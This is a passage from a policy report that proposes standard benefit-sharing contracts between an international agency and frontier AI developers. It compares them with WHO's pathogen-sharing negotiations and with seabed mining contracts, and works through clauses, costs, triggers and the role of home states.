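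Apple went further in June 2026, when it announced that its new assistant, Siri AI, would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with that year's software, and gave no date for its release. *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the dispute concerned the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires Apple to support rival assistants. Apple still planned to offer the assistant on Macs and watches in the EU. It withheld the product only on the devices where it objected to the rule, which cost it less than leaving the market and put pressure on regulators.

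In Italy, by contrast, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in March 2023 after an order from the data protection authority, then restored it about four weeks later with clearer privacy information and a form for objecting to the use of personal data. Italy could succeed alone because it asked for changes that cost OpenAI little, so the case is weak evidence that a country of its size could get a company to sign a contract that is expensive to comply with.

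The ban also harmed Italians. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the output of programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered, while more people in Italy used tools to get around such blocks. The quick recovery suggests that many users evaded the ban. A ban today would probably do more harm, because companies now build AI models into their own products.

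Weaker evidence suggests that regulation in general holds back local companies. *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* (Jones, 2025) describes a survey in which nearly 60% of small European technology companies said regulation had delayed their products, against 44% of small American ones. The survey came from a trade group for app developers, and companies' own explanations for delays are not very reliable.

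### Sales from abroad

A developer does not need an office in a country to sell there, since customers can reach its models over the internet. Governments can still act against local resellers. Eastmoney reports that about 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales came through partners such as Amazon and Google, which have staff, offices and data centres in many countries. A law could forbid such partners to resell models from developers that have not signed the standard contract. A government could also tell banks and card companies to block payments to the developer.

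Multinational customers are harder to deal with. A French company could buy access through its American subsidiary and let its staff in Paris use it. If the law counted sales by billing address, it would treat this one as American. The contract would need to count users where they work, and large customers would have to report where that is.

### Trade law and tariffs

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules on services generally forbid a member to treat one country's suppliers worse than another's. A member that has promised to open a sector must also treat foreign suppliers there no worse than its own. A condition that applies to every developer above a certain size is therefore easier to defend than one that names companies. But if all the companies above that size are American, the United States could argue that the condition discriminates in practice. The WTO allows exceptions for aims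 such as public order, health and privacy, but a demand for money or compute fits these poorly.

Some trade agreements also limit what a country can ask for. In their 2020 agreement, the United States, Mexico and Canada promised not to demand a program's source code as a condition of allowing its sale. Nobody has settled whether a model's trained parameters count as source code, so a contract requiring licences to the model would carry more legal risk in those countries than one requiring payments.

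A WTO case takes years, and since 2019 a country that loses one has usually been able to block the result by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no judges. Retaliation is the more immediate danger. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on digital services after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. That August Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on access to American chips for countries that had digital taxes or regulations. A 10% tariff on a country that exports $50 billion a year to the United States would amount to $5 billion, more than the contract in the example would yield for all its beneficiaries.

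Members could reduce this risk by joining at the same time, since the United States would find it harder to punish a large group than a single country. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that the EU renewed its push for a global AI agreement after Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress in November. The new Congress may be more open to international rules on safety, but letting other countries claim part of American companies' output would be a larger concession.

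### Models that anyone can download

A government cannot keep open-weight models out of its market by refusing their developers permission, because users can run them without the developers' help. Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on general benchmarks. Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

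This makes a country's threat to refuse a closed model more believable, because its users would have to use a model only a few months older. European companies are already moving some of their work to other models. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026) links this partly to the American export controls that briefly took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline worldwide in June 2026, and partly to cost. One company, Lindy, cut the cost of running its models by about 95% when it switched from Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.

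For the same reason, the market is worth less to a developer that signs, which has to compete there with models whose developers have promised nothing. If this competition cut the profit in the worked example from half of revenue to 30%, each country's market would be worth $0.36 billion a year to the developer, and nine countries would have to act together instead of six.

Governments could instead put the duty on whoever runs the model. Cloud providers and app companies in the country would pay a charge on sales of services built on models from developers that have not signed. The charge would cover most commercial use, but not companies or hobbyists running a downloaded model on their own machines. It would also make DeepSeek more expensive to run, which would annoy the local businesses that chose it because it was cheap.

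A regime also has to decide whether to count an open-weight release as a benefit, since poorer countries can use the model without paying its developer. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the AI Act exempts free and open models from some of the documentation it requires for closed ones, and that Meta had not decided whether to release its Muse Wonder model this way. Similarly reduced obligations in the benefit-sharing contract would encourage developers to publish their models. But a clinic without suitable chips would gain little from an open model, and a dangerous model would be impossible to recall.

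## Writing the contract

Members of a regime have to agree on what a company will owe in return for access, whichever control point they use. The model influenza contract, the SMTA2, gives them little to copy because most of it is blank. Negotiators of the PABS system have since worked out more details, and their proposals are the best starting point for an AI contract. No government has drafted one, so the sample clauses that follow are invented.

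### How much to fix in advance

The PABS negotiators disagree about whether states should put complete standard contracts in the annex or set binding minimum terms and leave WHO to negotiate the rest with each manufacturer. Buder (2026) reports in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* that more than 80 states submitted draft standard contracts in December 2025. Most belonged to the Africa Group or the Group for Equity, an alliance of mainly developing countries. Under these drafts, a company would have enforceable duties from the moment it gets access to a pathogen.

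The EU and other industrialised countries warned against imposing full duties on every user from the earliest research, even those that never sell a product. They argued that this would slow research, burden small companies and encourage users to bypass the system.

On 22 May 2026 the World Health Assembly extended the talks by a year and told negotiators to develop "legally binding contracts to be negotiated and signed with WHO". Buder thinks this leaves less room for voluntary commitments. But because the contracts are still "to be negotiated", both sides can keep their positions on how much of the terms to fix beforehand.

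Accounts of the EU's position differ. Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, reports that the EU opposes standard contracts and that its chief negotiator has criticised a "transactional approach", but Buder says the EU's proposal includes binding contracts. The EU probably accepts that manufacturers will sign some kind of agreement with WHO but resists fixed terms that apply as soon as manufacturers get access.

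The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without an agreement. According to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026), the Brazilian ambassador who co-chairs the talks saw considerable progress on access and benefits. Negotiators will meet again in January, February and March, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the target date.

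A compromise text from March shows how states could fix some terms and negotiate others. Under the IGWG Bureau's *WHO Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing System* (2026), a draft by the officials who steer the talks, every participating manufacturer would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its production in a pandemic. It would donate at least 10% of its production and reserve the rest of the 20% for WHO at affordable prices, with some flexibility for individual companies. It would also make annual payments and choose at least two further benefits from a list of five, which includes licences and joint research.

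An AI regime should fix more than this. The main reason for standard terms is that each developer will compare its terms with its rivals' and ask for a discount. Saving time is a weaker reason, because there are so few frontier developers that an international agency could negotiate with each one. An equal-treatment clause, under which a concession to one company goes to all, would help the agency refuse discounts. Suppose five developers each earn $60 billion a year and owe 1% of revenue. Halving the rate for one would cost the agency $300 million a year, but halving it for all five would cost $1.5 billion. The drawback is that the agency could no longer offer a special deal to win over the last holdout.

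The definitions, rates, triggers and transfer rules should therefore be the same for everyone. The agency and the company could still negotiate how to deliver the benefits, such as which data centres will hold the reserved capacity and which languages a model should support.

### Who has to sign

The bureau's draft sets different duties for three groups of users, and manufacturers would owe the most. Other commercial users, such as a biotechnology firm that develops vaccines but does not make them, would pay annually and choose one further benefit. Universities and other non-commercial users would have to give scientists from the laboratories that supplied the material a part in their research and try to make them co-authors. They would only have to consider offering other benefits, such as training or money. If they planned to use the material commercially, they would have to tell WHO and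 sign a contract where appropriate.

An AI contract needs a similar line between large developers and everyone else. Training compute is a poor test, because Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than the common legal benchmark of 10^26 operations. Revenue is easier to measure but misses a laboratory that has raised billions and sells nothing yet, as well as a company that gives its models away. Spending on compute would catch both. One possible wording combines the last two tests:

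> "Developer" means a company that, together with its affiliates, trains general-purpose AI models and either earns more than $1 billion a year from AI products or uses computing capacity worth more than $500 million a year.

At $3 an hour for an Nvidia H200, $500 million rents about 19,000 chips for a year. Few universities use that many, so most would fall outside the definition. A firm that adapts DeepSeek's model for lawyers would also fall outside it, unless its own training or sales grew very large.

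Smaller companies could sign a short version that imposes no duties until they pass one of the thresholds. This would address much of the EU's objection. A start-up would probably accept the terms more readily than an established company, because it would expect the duties to apply only if it succeeded.

### What the company gets

The model SMTA2 leaves the provider's obligations blank, but an AI company will want to know exactly what it will get for signing. A contract for compute should state how much the company may rent or buy, for how long, and on what grounds the regime can refuse. A company will value access less if a government can withdraw it at any time, as Chinese developers probably do with access to American chips.

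The regime can also offer legal certainty. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports Pakistan's argument that finding a pathogen sequence somewhere is different from having "timely, lawful, transparent, and traceable access". Pakistan was responding to the view that manufacturers can get sequences elsewhere. The same argument would work best on AI companies with auditors and outside shareholders, which could not easily build a business on smuggled chips. It would do little to persuade a company whose own government helps it avoid the rules.

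A promise against double charging could be worth even more. Under the bureau's draft, a manufacturer that complies with its WHO contract would face no additional benefit-sharing measures on the same matters. An AI developer would want similar protection, because any number of countries could demand a share of its worldwide revenue. But the agency cannot promise this by itself. Only states can give up their right to impose charges, so each member would have to accept the limit in the underlying agreement. The exemption should cover only benefit-sharing, so that a developer would still owe ordinary taxes and copyright royalties.

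Separate deals between governments could undermine what the contract offers. By late April 2026 the United States had signed nearly three dozen agreements requiring countries to share pathogen samples and data with it in return for health aid, according to Health Policy Watch's *Despite Delays, Negotiations Over Critical PABS Annex to WHO Pandemic Treaty*. If a member of an AI regime could make a similar deal to supply compute, developers would have less reason to sign. Members should therefore agree not to supply large developers that refuse the contract.

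### Why "10% of production" doesn't translate

A vaccine maker can promise a tenth of its output because a dose is a clear unit. WHO can count doses, compare deliveries, and send doses to countries without their own factories. In a pandemic, everyone also wants the same product at once, so a guaranteed share is valuable even if the company charges for it.

An AI company has no comparable unit. It produces text, code, images and actions by software agents, and it bills for many of these in tokens, which are fragments of words. A token from a small, cheap model is worth much less than one from the company's best model, so a company that owed 10% of its tokens could supply them all from its worst model.

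The company also decides how to divide its chips between serving customers, training new models and research. If "production" meant only what customers use, the company could reduce its duty by moving chips to training. In normal times, most countries can buy as much AI as they can afford, so there may be no shortage for a reserved share to relieve.

A share of computing capacity is the closest equivalent to a share of vaccine doses. The agency can measure it in chip-hours (one chip-hour is an hour's use of one chip), and the chips can run whichever model is needed in the emergency. But just as a government needs refrigerators, syringes and nurses to use vaccine, it needs a model, software, engineers and a reliable internet connection to use chip-hours. It also still depends on the supplier after delivery, because a company can cut off an AI service that a hospital uses every day but cannot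 take back an injected dose.

### Which benefits to ask for

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a GovAI report, compares sharing the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Oxford's Martin School, has three aims: redistributing AI's economic gains, providing technology transfer and training, and preventing dangerous capabilities from spreading. A contract has to trade off these aims because the benefits that give recipients the most independence tend to be the hardest to take back.

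| Benefit | Value to the recipient | Cost to the company | Ease of checking | Risk of spreading dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved compute | High for countries with engineers and good connections | High when chips are short | Good, since cloud providers meter use | Low for running approved models, high for unrestricted training |
| Low-price model access | Immediate and broad, but the company can withdraw it | Low if users would not have paid full price | Good for price, poor for quality | Moderate, since the company can monitor use |
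| Licence to a model's parameters | Lasting, if the recipient can run the model | Potentially very high | Good | High for the best general models, and permanent |
| Training for engineers and officials | Lasting, if they stay | Low | Good for attendance, poor for results | Usually low |
| Money | Recipients can spend it on whatever they need | The sum paid | Good, with audited accounts | Very low |

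**Compute.** Dennis and colleagues see compute as a flexible benefit because a cloud provider can adjust or withdraw it and the recipient can use it for many purposes. But they warn that it is of little use on its own. About a third of the world's population lacked reliable internet access, and only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. Limiting reserved compute to inference, which means running existing models, would reduce the risk that someone uses it to train a dangerous one. Cloud providers could help by classifying each customer's workload as training or inference.

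**Model access.** In January 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Dennis and colleagues noted at the time that no leading developer set prices by country. OpenAI has since begun to do so, launching a plan in India in August 2025 for less than $5 a month. A contract that merely required low prices might therefore give recipients nothing new. Only discounts below the lowest price the company already offers should count.

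Quality is harder to guarantee than price. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on international benefit-sharing, suggests that the United States could share models without giving up its lead by offering versions one to three generations old, slowing them down, monitoring their use or keeping the power to cut off access. These limits lower the risk but can make the benefit worthless. The best open-weight models are only about three months behind the frontier, so a discounted model a generation old may be worse than one the recipient can download free.

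Recipients also need protection against losing access. T7's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper addressed to the G7 countries, recommends binding access rights and continuity clauses. A continuity clause could require the company to give six months' notice before withdrawing a model that a public service relies on. The clause cannot help if the home state orders the company to withdraw the model, as happened when American export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline worldwide in June. In that case, the contract should require the company to pay the cash value of the access it can no longer provide.

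The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) proposes patent pools, in which companies license their inventions together, and different licence terms for different countries. Both have helped poorer countries get medicines. They would probably achieve less with AI, because developers keep their main assets, model parameters and training methods, secret instead of patenting them. A contract could more safely require companies to license narrow models, such as one that reads chest X-rays, while keeping general models on their own servers.

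Training people carries less risk, but they may leave. Dennis and colleagues cite a finding that only about one in five AI researchers trained in India were still working there in 2022. Funding research posts at local universities would help more than paying for courses alone.

**Money.** Payments are the easiest benefit to check and the least dangerous. They leave recipients free to buy electricity or vaccines if they need those more than AI. But a poor country that receives only money still has no say in how companies develop AI, and its government may not pass the money on. States would have to decide whether to divide the fund equally, by population or by need. They should settle this outside the company's contract so that a dispute about distribution does not delay payment.

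A reasonable contract would require two main contributions, an annual payment and a reserve of inference compute for emergencies. Companies could choose a smaller third contribution from discounts, narrow licences and training. Letting them choose the main contributions too would repeat a weakness of the influenza contracts, under which none of the fourteen listed manufacturers chose to license its technology.

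### Pledges from profits

The best-known proposal for AI companies to share their profits is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues published in 2020. A company would promise in advance to donate part of its profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of world economic output. An independent trust or international body could distribute the money. The promise would cost little at first because nobody would know which developer, if any, would earn that much.

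The threshold makes the pledge easy to sign but postpones the benefits, perhaps forever. The world economy produces about $120 trillion a year, so a threshold of 0.1% would mean annual profits of $120 billion. Alphabet made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising. Most specialist AI developers have yet to make a steady profit.

A pledge also needs someone who can enforce it. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to its non-profit parent. Dennis and colleagues reported that OpenAI was planning to abandon this structure to attract investors, and the company removed the cap in its October 2025 restructuring. A contract with an international agency would be harder to undo, because the company would need the agency's agreement to change it. Signing early is still a good idea, and the short contract for start-ups would apply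 it.

The PABS negotiators disagree about how much companies should pay. Health Policy Watch reports that some countries want payments to cover only the system's running costs, while others want them to reflect the commercial value of the products. An AI agency similar in size to WHO's influenza network would need tens of millions of dollars a year, while even a small share of one leading AI developer's revenue would come to hundreds of millions.

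### What the terms would cost

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). A payment of 1% of revenue would have yielded $170 million, while a share of operating profit would have yielded nothing. Net profit would be an even worse basis for payment, because the company's net loss of $23.3 billion came mostly from an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares.

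The cost of reserving compute depends on more assumptions. The estimates in the table use the price of $3 an hour for an H200 and assume the agency uses the chips around the clock.

| Term | Calculation | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue | 1% × $17 billion | $170 million a quarter |
| 10% of Anthropic's third-quarter operating profit | Operating loss | Nothing |
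| 10,000 chips all year | 10,000 × 8,760 hours × $3 | $263 million a year |
| 10,000 chips for a 90-day emergency | 10,000 × 2,160 hours × $3 | $65 million per emergency |
| 10% of a million chips for a 90-day emergency | 100,000 × 2,160 hours × $3 | $648 million per emergency |

If the rental price were $6, the last three figures would double. The price only roughly reflects what the company would lose. A developer with idle chips would lose little, while one that is already turning customers away would lose sales. Anthropic attributed its operating loss mainly to expensive short-term computing contracts, so it might have to pay well above the usual price to replace reserved chips at short notice.

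A developer could reduce the loss by taking the chips from training rather than from serving customers, because cutting off paying customers would do more lasting damage. It can save its progress, pause a training run for 90 days and then resume, though its rivals would gain three months on it.

Even 10,000 chips would be a lot for recipients. If each chip generated 1,000 tokens a second and answering a nurse's question took 5,000 tokens, the chips could handle about 170 million questions a day. A large frontier model would run more slowly, but the lack of internet connections at clinics would still limit use more than the number of chips. The agency should therefore start with a smaller reserve and spend some of the money on connecting clinics.

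The cash would also be small relative to global poverty. At the third-quarter rate, 1% of Anthropic's revenue would be $680 million a year, or about a dollar for each of the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty. That could still pay for several large vaccine or electricity programmes, and payments from five or six developers of similar size would total a few billion dollars a year.

A higher rate costs the company money even when it makes no profit. A 1% payment would have increased Anthropic's operating loss by 30%. Investors might tolerate this if every competitor paid too, but a company that expected to pay alone would have good reason to refuse.

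### Choosing the trigger

**A declared emergency.** This trigger would work best for reserved compute, because an existing institution can declare that the emergency has begun. A clause might read:

> When the Director-General of WHO declares a pandemic emergency, the company shall within 72 hours give the agency use of 10% of its computing capacity for up to 90 days, to run models the agency has approved.

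The expected cost depends heavily on which level of emergency triggers the contract. WHO has declared at least nine public health emergencies of international concern since April 2009, but only two, influenza in 2009 and COVID-19, became pandemics. At these rates, a five-year contract would cover about 2.6 emergencies or 0.6 pandemics. For the developer with a million chips, the expected cost would be about $1.7 billion if any declared emergency triggered the contract and $370 million if only a pandemic did. The time limit also affects the cost, because an emergency can last for years. WHO declared one over polio in 2014 and has renewed it for more than a decade.

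The PABS negotiators face the same choice. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that some developed countries want access to pathogens that could cause smaller emergencies but won't promise products during those emergencies. Health Policy Watch sees the EU becoming more willing to accept some duties in such emergencies. Under the bureau's draft, manufacturers would donate products only in a pandemic. In smaller emergencies they might, for example, give WHO priority and affordable prices. An AI contract could likewise require free compute in a pandemic and discounted compute in smaller emergencies.

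A health emergency is a useful trigger only for help with health. No international body declares emergencies over AI-enabled cyberattacks or sudden job losses. States could create a body to do so, but governments would probably disagree about whether an emergency existed, especially if the responsible company was based in one of their countries.

Under a **capability threshold**, duties would begin when a model can do certain things, such as most of the work in a list of occupations. This would tie the contract to the technology itself, so duties could begin even if the technology's effects arrive before the company's profits. But the threshold is hard to measure, because the company runs the model and can influence its test results. The company can also keep a strong model for internal use, where outsiders may not know that it exists. A published test soon becomes outdated, but keeping the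 test secret leaves the company unsure when its duties will start.

The PABS negotiators have a similar problem with undiscovered pathogens. Ramakrishnan reports that they are converging on a regularly updated list of known pathogens, together with criteria for new ones. They still disagree about whether the definition should "include" these two groups or be limited to them. Many developing countries want the closed definition because it would make each side's duties clear. An AI regime could list specific capabilities, such as finding serious software flaws without human help, and let an expert panel add others by published criteria. A closed list would suit companies better, since they could estimate before signing how likely the trigger was to be met.

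Capability is a poor trigger for payments because even a good measure of it gives little indication of how much money a company can share. In the economic model used in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025), whether AI profits could support broad transfers depends on capability, the cost of deploying AI, the structure of the market and the share of the gains that governments can claim. Raising that share from a low level to 33% can help as much as a large advance in capability. A company with a very capable AI model might also earn little from it if several competitors offered something similar. Capability would work better as a trigger for duties that concern the capability itself. For instance, a company whose model can find serious software flaws could owe member states early access so that they can repair their own systems.

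The charge should start at a revenue threshold, because an auditor can check revenue and a company has it long before it has steady profits. The charge should apply only to revenue above the threshold. If a company instead owed 1% of all its revenue once it passed $10 billion, the dollar that took it past that point would cost it $100 million, and it would have a strong reason to delay sales. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would owe 1% of the $58 billion above the threshold, or $580 million a year.

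The contract should assess revenue every quarter, because revenue can change quickly. Anthropic's rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If the assessment relied on a full year's accounts, the first payment would come long after the company passed the threshold.

The contract also needs to define revenue precisely. A 1% charge on all of Anthropic's sales would have yielded about $170 million for the third quarter. It would have yielded only about $90 million if the contract counted just direct sales and partners such as Amazon and Google still handled 47% of the total, as they did in 2025. Google is a harder case because it uses AI to improve search and advertising as well as selling it separately. Charging all of Alphabet's revenue would make it pay for businesses that depend little on AI, but charging only AI subscriptions would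 miss much of what it gains from AI.

A charge on compute would avoid this problem. At 3 cents per chip-hour, a developer running a million H200s all year would pay about $263 million, whether it sold subscriptions, showed advertisements or gave its models away. Faster chips would need a higher rate, perhaps one based on total processing performance, the measure that American export controls use. Cloud providers could add the charge to their monthly bills, but Google and other companies with their own data centres would have to report their use.

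The best contract would use each trigger for a different duty. Revenue or compute would determine regular payments, and a WHO declaration would release the reserved chips. Crossing a capability threshold would require the company to provide early access for defence. A company could then price each duty separately, and a dispute about a capability test would not stop the payments.

### Passing things on

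An onward-transfer clause in an AI contract has to cover what the company receives and also what it provides. A developer that has signed might rent out spare compute to one that has not, so the contract should forbid this above a set amount:

> The company shall not supply more than $10 million of computing capacity a year to any Developer that has not signed this contract.

The bureau's draft takes a similar approach with pathogens. A laboratory in the network could send material outside the network only if the recipient committed to sign a contract or accept the terms for its type of user.

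The company's own models are harder to handle because the company can require a developer to sign the contract before licensing a model privately, but can't require this of everyone who downloads published parameters. Forbidding publication would deprive poorer countries of useful free models, while allowing it might let an unsigned rival build on the company's work. The contract could permit publication if the model passes the company's safety tests, but leave the company's own duties unchanged. A developer that earned nothing from its open models would still owe a charge based on compute.

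Recipients could also abuse the arrangement. A ministry that gets model access for $1 when the normal price is $10 could sell it to businesses abroad for $5. Dennis and colleagues note that people could use virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, to pay another country's lower price. Both kinds of abuse would be easier to detect if discounts went only to named hospitals, schools and public agencies rather than to everyone in a country. Emergency compute needs tighter limits, because a recipient could otherwise lend it to a company that export controls bar from buying chips.

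### Affiliates and successors

A large company could sign through a subsidiary with few assets, while other parts of the group own the chips and collect the revenue. The parent company should therefore sign and take responsibility for every business it controls. The WHO closed a similar gap for contractors in 2019.

If the contract covers the whole corporate group, a charge on total revenue would also count income unrelated to AI. After xAI bought the social network X in March 2025, for example, the charge would have included X's advertising revenue. The contract should make the parent company responsible for all the duties but base payments only on AI products or compute.

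A developer may also pass its business to another company without a normal sale. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of the founders and most of the staff of Inflection, an AI developer, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly to license its models. Inflection continued to exist as a separate company. A clause that applied only to mergers would have left its duties with a firm that had lost most of its research team. A broader version would cover such deals:

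> The company shall not sell or exclusively license its leading models to another company, transfer most of its computing contracts to that company, or agree to let that company hire most of its research staff, unless the other company accepts this contract.

The rule covers only deals that the company makes. It could not stop researchers from leaving one at a time, particularly in California, where most agreements not to work for a competitor are void. But if their new employer grew large enough to meet the definition of a developer, it would have to sign the contract to get access.

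The contract should remain binding if the developer changes its legal form, since a restructuring like OpenAI's could otherwise end some of the developer's duties. If the developer goes bankrupt, whoever buys its models should take over its duty to keep public services running for the notice period, though a bankruptcy court might refuse to enforce this.

### Duration and revision

A short contract would let the agency adjust the terms as the technology changed, but would also give companies frequent chances to leave. The length of notice matters as much as the length of the contract. If a company could leave with 30 days' notice, it might do so when the first reports of a new virus appeared. One possible wording is:

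> This contract lasts for five years. Either party may end it with 18 months' notice. Any duty whose trigger occurs before the contract ends remains in force until the company has performed it.

Under the bureau's draft, states would review the PABS system within five years and every five years after that, with extra reviews if needed. That is too slow for the technical terms of an AI contract. An expert committee could update the list of capabilities, the reference chip and its price every year, while states kept control of the rates and main duties.

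Companies will worry that annual updates could raise their costs without their consent. A cap would reassure them and make the agency's promise to limit its demands more believable. For example, the contract could limit the combined value of payments and emergency compute to 2% of a company's revenue in any year. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, the cap would be $1.36 billion. If Anthropic ran a million chips, this would just cover a 1% payment on all its revenue and one 90-day reservation of 10% of its capacity. A second pandemic call in the same year would exceed the cap, so the agency would have to pay for the extra compute. A developer with little revenue would need a cap based on its compute spending instead.

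The reserve's value over time also depends on whether the contract states it as a number of chips or as a share of the company's compute. A promise of 10,000 H200s would lose value as better chips appeared, while a promise of 10% of capacity would grow with the company. The percentage is fairer to recipients, but it requires the company to disclose how much compute it has, which most developers keep secret. An auditor could confirm the total to the agency without publishing it.

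States may still want to change the main terms during the five years, perhaps because AI has become far more profitable than they expected. Companies would be less willing to sign if states could impose such changes on existing signatories, so new terms should apply only to new and renewed contracts. All the contracts should expire on the same day, regardless of when each company signed. Otherwise, some companies could keep cheaper terms for years while their rivals paid more.

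## Securing the consent of the companies' home states

An international agency can sign contracts for the regime only if states give it the power to do so. The companies' own governments matter even more, because a contract with the agency does not free a company from its national law. Deep-sea mining is the best test of both problems. An international body has signed standard contracts with mining companies and other contractors since 2001, but one of those companies is now asking the United States for permission to mine many of the same areas.

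### What an agency needs before it can sign

An agency needs legal personality, which allows it to make contracts, own property and bring claims in its own name. States usually grant this in the agency's founding treaty. An informal group such as the G7 lacks it, but could ask an existing agency to sign the contracts, or could set up a foundation under one country's law. Gavi, which bought COVID-19 vaccines for poorer countries, is a Swiss foundation. Governments could start an AI scheme in the same way before agreeing on a treaty.

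The agency's members must also give it a mandate. In 1996 the International Court of Justice refused to answer WHO's question about the legality of nuclear weapons because the question fell outside WHO's work. By the same reasoning, WHO could probably sign contracts for emergency compute in a pandemic, but not for a share of all AI revenue.

Finally, the agency needs something to offer companies that sign its contract, as WHO offers virus samples. Its member states would have to provide this by passing laws that make the contract a condition for buying chips, renting compute or selling AI services.

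### How a home state can block a signed contract

| What the state can do | Example | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Ban exports | India held back most exports of the Serum Institute's COVID-19 vaccine from March to November 2021, including doses for poorer countries | Keep part of the reserve abroad |
| Put domestic orders first | In the 2009 influenza pandemic, Australia had the manufacturer CSL meet domestic demand before it shipped vaccine to the United States | A promise from the state to spare the reserved share |
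| Sanction the agency | In February 2025 the United States authorised sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court | Very little while the company is under that state's law |
| Offer the same input without conditions | The United States accepts applications to mine seabed that an international body has already allocated | Withhold other inputs that members control |

The American government has strong powers of this kind. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can make companies fill government orders before other orders. Defence officials reportedly threatened to use the act against Anthropic in February 2026, in a dispute over military uses of its models.

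Suppose a developer owes the agency 100,000 chips in a pandemic, with three-quarters of them in the United States, and there is an even chance that the US government keeps those chips for domestic use. The agency would get 62,500 chips on average, but only 25,000 if the government kept the chips in the United States. Requiring the developer to hold half the chips abroad would raise that minimum to 50,000.

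Reserved chips in Kenya would be no help if American export controls took the model running on them offline, as they did with Fable 5. The agency should also keep an approved open-weight model ready as a substitute.

### Contracts for the deep seabed

Parts of the Pacific floor, far outside any country's waters, are covered with potato-sized lumps containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea treats the international seabed as the common heritage of humankind. The International Seabed Authority regulates mining there and has 171 member states plus the EU, according to RIFS's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026).

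The Authority signs exploration contracts directly with companies, states and state enterprises. Its regulations include standard clauses that every contractor accepts, and these settle much more than the model influenza contract does:

| Term | Influenza contract (SMTA2) | Seabed exploration contract |
|---|---|---|
| What the company gets | Virus material, with the provider's duties left blank | The exclusive right to explore a defined area |
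| What it gives | A share of vaccine output or other products in a pandemic | Survey data, training for people from developing countries and usually a reserved area |
| Duration | Left to the parties | 15 years, with extensions of up to five years |
| Governing law | Left to the parties | The contract, the Authority's rules, the Convention and other international law |
| Disputes | Arbitration | A chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), or arbitration in some cases |
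| Role of a state | None | A member state must sponsor the company |

A state can sponsor a company only if the company has its nationality or is controlled by the state or its nationals. The sponsor must use its own laws to make the company comply. In a 2011 opinion, the ITLOS chamber described this as a duty to make the best possible efforts, so a sponsor does not guarantee the result. If a sponsor withdraws, the company must find another or lose its contract.

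Sponsorship would give an AI agency a government to turn to when a developer failed to meet its contractual obligations. But sponsors may side with the company. Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 12,000 people, sponsors a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company and hopes to earn money from its mining. Greenpeace argues that the sponsorship agreement, revised in May 2025, shows that the subsidiary was preparing for mining outside the Authority's system.

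The reserved areas are the most original form of benefit-sharing in the system. An applicant usually proposes an area large enough for two mines and divides it into halves of equal estimated value. The Authority gives the applicant one half and reserves the other for developing countries or for its own future mining company. The applicant provides this benefit when the contract begins, so it cannot default on it later. An AI regime could similarly require a developer to fund a small public data centre before receiving its own allocation of compute.

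The benefit may not stay with the countries it is meant for. Nauru's company, which obtained its exploration area from the reserved areas, is wholly owned by The Metals Company. An AI agency would need to check who owns the recipients of reserved compute, or a foreign developer could set up a local company to claim it.

The Authority still has no mining revenue to share because it has not finished the rules for commercial mining. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that the Authority has been working on the rules since 2014 and will resume negotiations in March 2027. One unresolved issue is how to share the financial benefits.

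### The Metals Company's American application

The United States never joined the Convention. A 1980 American law lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license seabed mining in international waters, but NOAA had never issued a permit for commercial mining. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up such permits. Within days The Metals Company applied through an American subsidiary, TMC USA.

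The company already held exploration contracts with the Authority through two other subsidiaries, Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI) and a company that Tonga sponsors. In July 2025 the Authority's 36-member Council began investigating whether contractors were complying with their contracts. All 21 contractors replied that nothing put them at risk of non-compliance. The Authority's legal and technical experts then picked two for further questions.

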